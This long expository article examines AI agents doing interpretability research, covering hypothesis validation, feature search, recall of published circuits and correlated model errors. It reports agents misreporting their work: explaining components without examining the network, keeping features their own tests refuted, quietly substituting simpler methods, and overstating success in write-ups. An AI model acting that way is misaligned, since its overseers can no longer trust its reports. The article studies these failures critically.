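The prompt for the next stage labels every hypothesis "validated", even one that HyVE kept only because its three rounds had run out, and the prompt for the final summary states that all components have been validated. If the final account then presents a guess as a tested result, the error comes partly from the model and partly from the people who wrote the prompts. They could fix this by attaching its test results to each hypothesis. Khan and colleagues themselves recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to a human reviewer.

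### The same model without the workflow

HyVE's instructions require at least one causal intervention in every validation. To test the effect of HyVE's workflow, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks, with 55 components, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code had the same information as HyVE but didn't have to follow a set workflow.

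| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran a causal intervention | 15 |
| Relied only on observation | 12 |
| Inferred the task from the examples and never loaded the network | 4 |

It still described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time. (This figure matches 23 out of 30 tasks but no whole number out of 31, so the score may leave out one task.) HyVE did better on tags and role descriptions. Checking only whether the agent named the right task would not have distinguished the cases with an intervention from the four in which the agent gave an explanation without looking inside the network.

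The 12 cases in which Claude Code relied only on observation have clear human precedents. Researchers based early neuron labels on top-activating examples alone. The first account of group multiplication is a milder case, since it was tested with interventions, but they could not distinguish it from rival explanations.

None of the human cases described so far resembles the four in which Claude Code reported the roles of components without ever loading the network. But a paper based on such work would be unlikely to pass review, so any similar human cases would probably not appear in the published record.

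The comparison measures what Claude does by default rather than what it can do, since the same model runs interventions when its instructions require them. The error rates here therefore depend on the agent's setup as well as the model. A different prompt or set of helper functions would change how often Claude tests a causal claim, and Khan and colleagues note that their results reflect one agent design.

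### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The 84 networks are small and artificial, so the researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained on ordinary text. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how this model completes sums such as "42+20+15=". They found that it can go through nearly half of its layers without combining the numbers. Layers 15 and 16 then move the numbers to the last position, where the remaining layers compute the answer. A version of the model restricted to this route still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

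This earlier work did not establish each component's role, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components by experiment, using 99 sums that the model answers correctly. The answer key is therefore a human explanation, though a carefully tested one. In the table, "L16H21" means head 21 in layer 16, and A, B and C are the three numbers in order.

| Component | Role according to the researchers | Accuracy without it |
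|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | Carries A to the last position | 19.2% |
| L15H13 | Carries B to the last position | 37.4% |
| L15H3 | Carries C to the last position | 74.7% |
| L15H31 | Backup for C | 98.0%, or 41.4% if L15H3 is also missing |
| L16H1 | Second backup for C | No drop, or 12.1% if both other C heads are also missing |
| MLP in layer 20 | Prepares features for the arithmetic | 73.7% |
| MLP in layer 29 | Output points towards the answer, but the model does not need it | 100% |
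| MLP in layer 31 | Same | 99.0% |
| L26H3 and L28H18 | Same, with attention mostly on positions other than the numbers | 100% |

The researchers kept the last four components to see whether an agent would mistake a signal that accompanies the answer for a cause of it. The layer-31 MLP is the easiest to mistake for a cause. Under the logit lens, the right answer is among its five highest-scoring tokens for 56.6% of the sums. This is less impressive after a simple control, which shows that the MLP raises other numbers in the sum almost as much. The average score was 15.7 for the answer, 15.1 for A alone and 14.6 for A + B.

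Three human raters compared the agents' descriptions with the reference roles. Claude had eight right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 had six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had one right, two partly right and seven wrong, although its role descriptions had been the best on the benchmark by a very small margin. According to Khan and colleagues, Gemini often treated positional or logit-lens signals as causes. Only four of the ten components were decoys, so at least three of its wrong descriptions were of components that carry or process the numbers.

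Claude's first test of head L16H1 was useful because its prediction could fail, which was not true of the spam plan. Claude proposed that the head was a main carrier of C and predicted that removing it would lower accuracy. Accuracy did not fall, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with the two stronger C heads. This time accuracy fell sharply.

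Gemini worked under the same rule that every validation must include an intervention, so the rule alone does not prevent the error. The choice of measure may matter. When the researchers patched the layer-29 MLP with its activation from another sum, the score of the other sum's answer rose by about 1.3, but the model never changed its answer. An agent that measures scores could take this as proof that the MLP writes the answer, while one that measures accuracy would conclude that the model does not need the MLP. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with their critics over the same choice for the layer-8 MLP.

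The prompt may also have contributed. HyVE's standard instructions state that the listed components "have been identified as causally relevant to the task". If the researchers kept this sentence for Llama, it was misleading for the four decoys, and an agent that trusted the sentence would keep looking for a causal role until it found one. Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly did well, so the wording can't fully explain Gemini's result. The test also covered only ten components from a single circuit, so it is unclear whether Gemini is generally worse on natural models or was unlucky with this one.

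Human researchers have long mistaken correlated signals for causes, and an intervention with a suitable measure usually exposes the error. For example, removing the layer-31 MLP lowers accuracy by one percentage point, although the logit lens suggests a larger role. In the subspace illusion, the misleading evidence came from an intervention that researchers had designed and run properly. An agent that tested more causes would therefore mistake correlation for causation less often, but could still be misled by the subspace illusion.

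### Newer models on a related task

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in HyVE. The closest test of these newer models uses features instead of circuits. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents concepts such as Portuguese text or cats, and asked them to find the feature that best represents each one among 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, wrote their own test sentences and received the resulting activations. Each agent searched three times for each of the 20 concepts.

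The best agent's features distinguished texts with the concept from similar texts without it almost as well as features selected by human experts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 compared with 98.9. The gap was much wider when the researchers steered the model. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the concept appeared in its output. On this test, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

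Tan and colleagues read this as a weakness in causal validation, but the agents' only tool measured activations, so they had to choose a feature for steering without testing it. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features for steering, and had presumably already proved useful for it. The gap confirms that a feature that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it, but it doesn't show that the agents would have neglected to test for this if they could.

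The search records are better evidence about reasoning. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a cat feature, it found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", which gave 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.5. It concluded that the feature responds to the letters "cat" and rejected it. This test was well chosen, and the spam plan should have included one like it.

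The same model failed on Portuguese after designing an equally good test. It wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese version and 4.5 on the English one, and steering with it produced no Portuguese. Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which the agent dismissed as negligible in its report. Both agents ran an experiment that refuted their choice of feature, but kept the feature anyway.

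Tan and colleagues say that agents frequently misread measurements in this way, but individual cases don't give a rate. The cases do suggest that better test design would not be enough. In HyVE, the model that proposes a hypothesis also decides whether to support or refute it, so HyVE has no protection against this error either. The system in *Mechanist* (2026) adds a separate agent to verify that the reported results are reliable and come from completed experiments. But Claude Opus 4.7 runs every stage, so the verifier may overlook what the experimenter overlooked. Running the system on circuits with known roles would show how many wrong explanations it fails to catch.

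## Choosing which circuits to study and which results to show

In the studies of agents described so far, people chose what the agents would explain. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE its 84 circuits, and Tan and colleagues supplied the 20 concepts. Human researchers choose their own subjects, and they can make two errors in choosing what to study and what to show. The *streetlight effect*, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there, is studying what is easy to study and drawing conclusions about what is not. *Cherry-picking* happens later, when researchers show the results that fit a claim and leave out those that do not. Either error can occur without the other. For example, a team that studies only GPT-2 small can commit the first even if it publishes every failure, while picking tasks at random does not prevent a team from committing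 the second by publishing only the three that worked.

### Small models and tidy tasks

Sharkey and colleagues write, under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", that researchers deliberately chose tasks that are simple to define and to study mechanistically, and that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. The circuits listed in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) include the indirect-object circuit, a circuit that matches gendered pronouns to professions, and a pair of heads that completes "Mr D" with "urs". Researchers found all three in GPT-2 small or a two-layer toy model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), written for readers outside the field, also notes that the models are usually small and that nobody knows whether the findings hold across models.

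The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022) gives two reasons why focusing on easy cases is a problem. Simple networks doing simple tasks have few practical uses, and people can sometimes replace them with models that are interpretable by design. Studying easy cases may also lead researchers to adopt methods that fail on hard ones. For example, a method that assigns each feature to a single neuron is less general than one that allows combinations of neurons, but a researcher who studies only features that match single neurons might never notice.

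The indirect-object task also has the advantage that a person can write down a procedure for it before examining the model, which gave the researchers a good idea of what to look for. Nobody can write such a procedure for most of what a language model does.

The usual defense of studying well-understood settings is that researchers need to develop methods where they can tell whether the methods work. Sharkey and colleagues compare this with biologists' use of fruit flies, though findings about one organism may not carry over to others. The defense has some merit, since researchers exposed the layer-8 illusion and compared the rival accounts of group multiplication in such settings.

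*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also provides some direct evidence of transfer. It used the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small to make accurate predictions about a different, more complex task in GPT-2 Medium. The comparison also showed where to intervene to correct the larger model's mistakes. But this was a transfer to a bigger version of the same model, which is about the easiest kind, and GPT-2 Medium is still small, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

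Small models may not be the easiest to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models and finds that the attention mechanism is a better predictor of how tractable a circuit is than the number of parameters. In *multi-head attention*, which GPT-2 uses, every head has its own keys and values (the vectors that determine where a head attends and what it copies). In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share them. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly under ablation, while circuits in multi-head models of similar size were diffuse and changed with the input. If this holds more widely, researchers may have stayed with GPT-2 small partly out of habit. But three types of circuit are a narrow basis for such a claim, and the choice of those three may also have affected the result.

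Choosing a simple task leads to an error when someone infers from the results that circuit analysis can explain language models in general. Wang and colleagues made a claim about one task in one model, and the task's simplicity does not count against that claim. The critics give much better evidence that researchers habitually choose easy tasks than that anyone has drawn false conclusions from the results.

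In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposes choosing problems by their importance first and considering ease of study afterwards. He leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the studies of the layer-8 MLP and of group multiplication. His team now asks first which problems matter for the safety of advanced AI, then which of those suit interpretability researchers, and finally which of those it can test on today's models.

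Nanda also wants each project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test that stands in for the eventual goal. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they tried to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstruct a model, and he says he learned little from this. When the team tried to use the autoencoders, they found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researcher already had in mind. The reconstruction score was easy to measure but did not show this difference. Nanda still defends research led by curiosity, with a check after about two weeks on whether it has produced anything that passes an objective test.

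### What a success rate tells the reader

Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They object to papers that rely on individual, highly successful applications of a method, often in toy models, and cite a series of studies in which methods worked well on only a fraction of examples. They argue that researchers who study circuits should also try to explain neurons or subtasks picked at random, or picked by someone who wants the method to fail, and should report when the method works only in limited cases. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues found that evaluations on cases that nobody had hand-picked were still uncommon.

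*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports how often its method worked. The researchers studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the answer, computed in a simplified copy of the model. They write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and they describe their examples as success cases and a biased sample.

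How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, and it would be equally good if the method had failed on every other prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call such examples existence proofs.

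A reader who wants to use the method on a new prompt needs to know how often it works. The disclosed rate suggests that it will fail about three times in four, whereas someone who saw only the case studies might expect it to work most of the time.

The difference is larger when the method finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method would reveal a real mechanism 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the auditor's estimate to about 0.6%, but if it would do so only 25% of the time, the estimate falls only to 7.7%. A method that works on a quarter of prompts may not reveal a quarter of dangerous mechanisms, but Lindsey and colleagues also write that a failure to find problems would be only a very modest reason to think a model safe.

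The success rate has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They found it hard to quantify, and they judged for themselves which results were "satisfying". They also chose which prompts to try, so the rate need not apply to prompts that someone else would choose. Nor does the rate show whether a failure occurred because the method missed a mechanism or because the mechanism was absent. For example, in a study of how the model writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the tool may have missed the features or the model may not have planned.

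As a further precaution, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of interventions, so a graph selected because it made a good story could still fail the test. They also report negative results. In the rhyming study, they intervened at each token in turn and found an effect only at the line break before the second line. The results for all positions are much stronger evidence that planning happens at the line break than the positive result alone would have been.

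### Four projects by autonomous agents

The best evidence on how agents choose comes from outside interpretability. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to propose ideas, plan experiments and evaluate the results. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the paper. Of the four machine-learning projects taken through the pipeline, three failed.

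| Project | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | The agent simplified the method and kept installing an outdated library | Failed during implementation |
| Planning with a tree search in an environment with random events | The agent dropped the tree search, and the test was too easy to separate the methods | Failed at evaluation |
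| Training a model of an environment on what an image model perceives instead of on pixels | The agent rebuilt the baseline in another framework and fed it dummy rewards | Failed at evaluation |
| Detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) from inconsistent answers | The detector failed, and the agents wrote about why | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for papers by AI systems |

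Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures. The agents fell back on defaults from their training data, drifted from the planned method when it became difficult, lost track of earlier decisions, claimed success too readily (mostly in their write-ups), lacked specialist knowledge, and designed weak experiments. Because there were only four projects, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 19% to 99%. Nobody counted how often each kind of failure occurred. But because Trehan and Chopra report all four projects, readers can see that the accepted paper was not typical.

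The first of the six failures looks like the streetlight effect, since the agent prefers what is familiar. In the Hanabi project, the agent was told to search for the latest version of a library, but it installed a well-known DeepMind library that is no longer maintained. After it was told to use an alternative, it blamed the alternative for an unrelated error and went back to the old library. In the jailbreak project, it loaded a dataset using the usual "prompt" and "response" columns and initially ignored a separate column with context that the prompts needed.

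The cause seems to be different, though. A researcher chooses GPT-2 small because it takes little compute to run and is well documented, and would probably switch if another model became easier to study. The agent returned to a library that did not work. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to patterns memorized in training. They inferred the cause from the errors and did not test it, but an agent looking for the easiest option would have kept the library that worked.

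The instructions also contributed in one case. The original code for the third project's baseline, a system called Dreamer, used TensorFlow. The prompt asked for "modern ML practices", which the agent took, not unreasonably, as a request for PyTorch. It rewrote all of the code, but the new baseline received rewards of zero and its performance ended up 95% below the published level, so any comparison with it was meaningless.

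The second failure, drifting from the plan, has more in common with the human streetlight effect. In the tree-search project, training had completed less than 1% of its steps after an hour. Because the original question had become hard to answer, the agent replaced the tree search, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard method. The evaluation agent caught the substitution and objected that the method's name no longer described the code. The test environment was also so easy that both methods avoided every catastrophe, so it could not distinguish between them.

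The human researchers in the same study, Trehan and Chopra, made a similar choice. After the early difficulties, they picked the jailbreak project as the one most likely to succeed, and they state that they put feasibility ahead of novelty. The study's one success therefore came partly from choosing an easier problem.

These different causes call for different remedies. Random sampling of tasks, which Räuker and colleagues recommend, would stop a human researcher from choosing only easy tasks, but it would do little about an agent that accepts the assigned task and then uses an old library. Trehan and Chopra had some success when they left libraries and datasets out of the early plans and supplied current documentation at the coding stage, but the agents still reverted after errors.

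In interpretability, human researchers' habits and agents' reliance on training data could reinforce each other. Human researchers have published a lot about GPT-2 small, so an agent that falls back on its training data will probably choose GPT-2 small too. Agents could also learn cherry-picking from the literature. Trehan and Chopra point out that researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so models have few examples of obvious approaches failing. Nobody has compared the models and tasks that interpretability agents choose on their own with those that human researchers choose.

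### Many tests and one report

An agent can also run more tests than a person, which makes cherry-picking easier even if each test is sound. If no effect exists and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one | Threshold per test that keeps this chance to about 5% |
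|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 0.05% |
| 144 (every head in GPT-2 small) | 7.2 | 99.9% | 0.035% |

Running more tests doesn't change the error rate per test, but it raises the chance that the researcher has something to report. Suppose a person runs ten independent tests and an agent runs a hundred, each test has a 5% false-positive rate, and both report only their best result. If there is nothing to find, the person will still report a finding 40% of the time, and the agent almost always will. The agent's error rate is therefore higher per report but not per test, and the rate per report is the one that affects readers.

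A positive test result is more trustworthy when the head was already likely to play the role being tested for. Suppose one head in a hundred plays the role, and the test detects it 80% of the time but also wrongly flags 5% of the other heads. On average, testing all hundred gives 0.8 true positives and 4.95 false ones, so a positive result is right about 14% of the time. If a researcher instead tests only heads that earlier work gives a 50% chance of playing the role, a positive result is right about 94% of the time. Reports of the two results could look identical unless they state how many heads were tested and why those heads were chosen.

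Assuming that tests are independent exaggerates the problem somewhat, because tests on the same model with the same sentences tend to err together. If they always did, a hundred tests would be no more likely to produce a false positive than one. Many interpretability results, such as the faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues compared, also have no false-positive rate. Three replacement values for the ablated parts, two kinds of part (heads or connections) and two orders of averaging already give 12 scores for one circuit. An agent could compute all 12 correctly and report only the highest.

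People can do this too, but more slowly. The arithmetic shows what an agent's speed makes possible, but not that agents report selectively more often than people do. Nobody has measured how many tests go unreported in a typical interpretability paper, whether by agents or by people.

### Testing everything

The same speed could reduce both errors. If tests are cheap, researchers have less reason to study only promising components, and reporting every result prevents cherry-picking. Labelling all 131,072 features of the autoencoder in Tan and colleagues' benchmark would cost about $800 at the $0.0061 per label that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate for their agent. A random sample of 400 features would be enough to estimate how often a method works to within about five percentage points. Labelling the sample would cost less than $3, though someone would still have to check the labels.

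Quick tests also make it easy to repeat a result. In the example with one real head in a hundred, an agent could rerun every positive result on new sentences. A head that passed both times would be the real one about 72% of the time, up from 14% after a single test. Repetition protects against chance but not against a misleading method. Repeating the patch in the layer-8 MLP, for example, would only have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

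Testing every component one at a time can still miss backups, such as head L16H1 in Llama-3-8B. An agent looking for backups in GPT-2 small by brute force would have to test 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Sharkey and colleagues note that even testing components singly takes a lot of compute when a model has many of them, as it does when researchers use sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers then use gradients to estimate which components matter and test only those. Because the estimate is approximate, this selection may leave out important components.

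To keep a complete set of results, Trehan and Chopra recommend logging everything. They told Claude Code to write a new log after every session, listing the work completed, the decisions with their reasons and the files changed, and never to delete, overwrite or summarize earlier logs. Few human researchers leave a record this detailed. However, the logs grew until the files became hard to manage. The agent that evaluated the experiments also tended to rely on summary reports instead of the raw output, so it missed obvious failures.

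An agent that writes its own log can also leave things out. It would be safer for the software that runs the tests to record each one automatically, including any that crash. A reader could then see whether a reported head was the only one tested or the best of 144, and apply the right threshold.

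## Agents that already know the published answer

A model trained on the interpretability literature may have already learned the answer to the question it is investigating. Haklay and colleagues found this in their own system, which re-analysed six published circuits. Even a complete log of an agent's tests does not show what it had learned beforehand.

### Six circuits explained again

Two of the circuits complete indirect-object sentences, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete a date range with a later year, supply the last letter of an acronym, name the colour of an object from a list, and report which object is in a given box. The agent received the components of each circuit one at a time, so it did not have to find them. Each came with its layer and head number, example sentences, and initial readings from the logit lens and the attention patterns. The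 agent's instructions were to run patching experiments and then describe the component in one to three sentences. A further prompt had the model group the components by function.

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the descriptions against the roles published in the original papers, and another score to measure how well the groups matched the published ones. They analysed every component three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis to average out differences between runs. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over about 450 component analyses.

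Neither the agent nor the one-pass system consistently matched the human explanations, but Haklay and colleagues judged both to be competitive. The agent's extra experiments gave it no consistent advantage. One likely reason is that the first readings often contained most of the answer. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (head 9 in layer 9), a name mover, between 81% and 87% of the attention in those readings went to the recipient's name, and the logit lens often gave that name a probability above 0.9. The agent then tried other verbs, swapped the names and added a third person. These were sensible tests, but a score that compares only the final description with a published one doesn't measure them.

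The agent's conclusion about head 9.9 also went beyond its evidence. The agent correctly said that the head attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. But it added that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions are reciprocal, a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

### What the model remembered

In a separate session without tools or web access, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect-object circuit. It named the paper and listed heads by layer and number. The list included all 16 heads that the published circuit has in five of the classes, but the model also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate token heads. In its notes before the answer, it wrote that the repeated name is the one to predict, which is backwards, but it described the task correctly in the answer.

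GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It got the two name movers in layer 9 right, but described two duplicate token heads as previous token heads and gave the paper a wrong title. A judge with partly wrong recall might accept a vague description because it resembles the known answer, or reject a good one because it conflicts with the incorrect recall. Access to the published roles should limit both problems.

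None of this was visible in the analysis. Claude did not say that it recognized the task, and its answers contained mistakes that a person with the paper open would not have made. Most of its explanations also avoided the paper's terms, although the one-pass system's description of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". Claude's silence does not show that it was hiding something, because it was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results and was never asked what it already knew.

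An agent can also reach a published answer without experiments by making an informed guess. When asked repeatedly about the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude always replied that it didn't know the findings. It still proposed that some heads link each object to its box, that others carry this information forward, and that late heads retrieve the object, which is broadly what the paper reports. But Claude placed these retrieval heads in layers 8 to 11, which would be late in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small. The published circuit is in Llama-7B, where the heads that retrieve the object are in layers 14 to 29. A score that rewards a plausible general description would not reflect this difference.

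### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the real one:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result.

Each system receives the real evidence at α = 0 and only shuffled numbers at α = 1. For the logit lens, for example, shuffling reassigns the probabilities to random tokens. The researchers ran both systems three times at each of seven values of α. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell clearly above that.

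If the systems had just written down what they remembered, accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1. It fell, which is good evidence that they used the experimental results. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because a system with no memory of the paper might also do well there. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and shuffling moves that 0.9 to an unrelated token.

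| α | "Mary" | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

(The table ignores the small probabilities of the other tokens.) At 0.7 the unrelated token is much more probable than the recipient's name, but it will usually be a different, meaningless token for each sentence, while the name appears near the top every time. A careful reader of ten such results could still find the pattern. A system that remembers the published answer could also find it, because it would know which of the two tokens to take seriously.

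The fall at high noise is also consistent with Claude relying partly on memory when the evidence was clean. A researcher who strongly expects a head to be a name mover will accept moderate evidence for it but give up the idea when the results are nonsense. Claude would produce the same curve if it treated its memory as a strong expectation.

The test would be more informative if evaluators hid the layer and head numbers, which would make a memorized list less useful. They could also give the system real results from another head instead of noise. If it received an induction head's results under the label 9.9 and still described a name mover, it would be answering from memory. Random noise can't produce this outcome because it doesn't point to a coherent alternative to the published role. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving this circuit out of their benchmark.

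### Scoring groups without the published explanation

Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that does not depend on the human explanation being correct. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. They swapped one set between two heads, measured how much the model's predictions changed, then did the same with the other set. If the predictions hardly change, the two heads probably have similar functions. They used these changes as distances between heads to compute a *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups.

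| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: average (best) | One-pass system: average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

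Claude knew the published groups for GPT-2 small (first row) and would have scored 0.21 by reproducing them. The agent averaged 0.03, so it did not usually copy them. This is reassuring about its honesty but less so about its competence, because its own groups were much less coherent than the published ones.

Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept. It can't detect recall, because groups copied from a good paper would also score well. But it can count against the human explanation, as it does for the coloured objects, where the published groups score only 0.02. In four of the five tasks, more coherent groups also tended to agree better with the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the rank correlation was 0.03.

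### A published label in doubt

The disputed previous-token head, head 2.6, belongs to this Pythia-160M circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) labeled it in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, where they followed circuits through the training of models of different sizes. They chose tasks that other researchers had already explained in other models, which gave them "clues as to how our models likely perform these tasks". To trace the indirect-object circuit, they looked for heads with the roles known from GPT-2 small. They accepted a head if removing it lowered the logit difference and it scored above 10% on a test for its role. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary.

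Haklay and colleagues found that head 2.6 attended most to the previous token in 42% of 150 passages of general text, so the true rate is probably between 34% and 50%. That is too low for a head that consistently attends to the previous token, but far higher than for a head with no such tendency. The label "previous-token head" may fit better in the indirect-object sentences for which Tigges and colleagues proposed it. With a threshold of, say, 10%, head 2.6 would easily qualify for the label despite attending most to the previous token in less than half of the passages.

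The circuit for tracking objects in boxes has a similar problem on a larger scale. The original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which attend to the right object and copy it to the output. After both of their systems disagreed with this label for several heads, Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the right object in at least half of the examples, and one did so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first more than half the time. The heads may still retrieve the right object as a group, but the label does not describe each of them.

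In both cases the agent's disagreement was useful because people followed it up with a larger test.

### Whether recall is a new error

Human researchers also know the literature, and it affects what they find. Tigges and colleagues searched for roles that earlier work had described, as most researchers would. This saves time and often gives the right answer, but it makes a familiar label easier to assign than an unfamiliar one. Humans and agents therefore both tend to let an expected answer influence how they read the evidence, although neither set of cases shows how often this produces a wrong label.

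An agent's prior knowledge is harder to detect than a human researcher's. Tigges and colleagues state in their paper that they had clues and where the clues came from, so readers can allow for this. Claude's reports didn't mention its knowledge, and the researchers discovered it only by asking in a separate session. Even asking has limits, since Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit but could still guess much of it. People also forget or omit the sources of their ideas, but a laboratory can give a problem to a person who hasn't read the paper, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training.

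Researchers who use agents in other fields have the same difficulty. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to re-analyse published finance papers. The models had probably seen most of these papers in training, along with critiques of some of them. The study acknowledges that it has no test for whether an agent recalled a paper or analysed it independently.

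### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

When several agents reach the same conclusion, their replications are weak evidence for it if they would probably have agreed even if it were wrong.

Suppose an agent that relies on its experiments confirms a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If five such agents independently confirm a label, the evidence favours it by (0.9/0.2)⁵, or about 1,845 to 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents all answer from the model's memory and confirm the label whatever their experiments show. Five confirmations then favour the label by only 1.59 to 1, barely more than the 1.58 to 1 from a single confirmation. Even if that chance is only 10%, five confirmations favour the label by only about 6 to 1.

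Memory is only one source of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Part of this agreement is due to the questions, since some wrong answers are tempting to everyone.

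Other studies convert such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The result is k, the number of judges, when their errors are uncorrelated, and 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent ones. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error. It doesn't mean that two judges could replace nine, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) make this point about their own figures in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The table also includes *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops.

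| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to current agents. The three models, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

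People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same items is 5.8 effective votes, which is probably too high because the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Interpretability researchers may be less independent than these annotators or forecasters, since they are a small community that uses the same tools and reads the same work. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, or between those of interpretability agents.

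### Copies of one model

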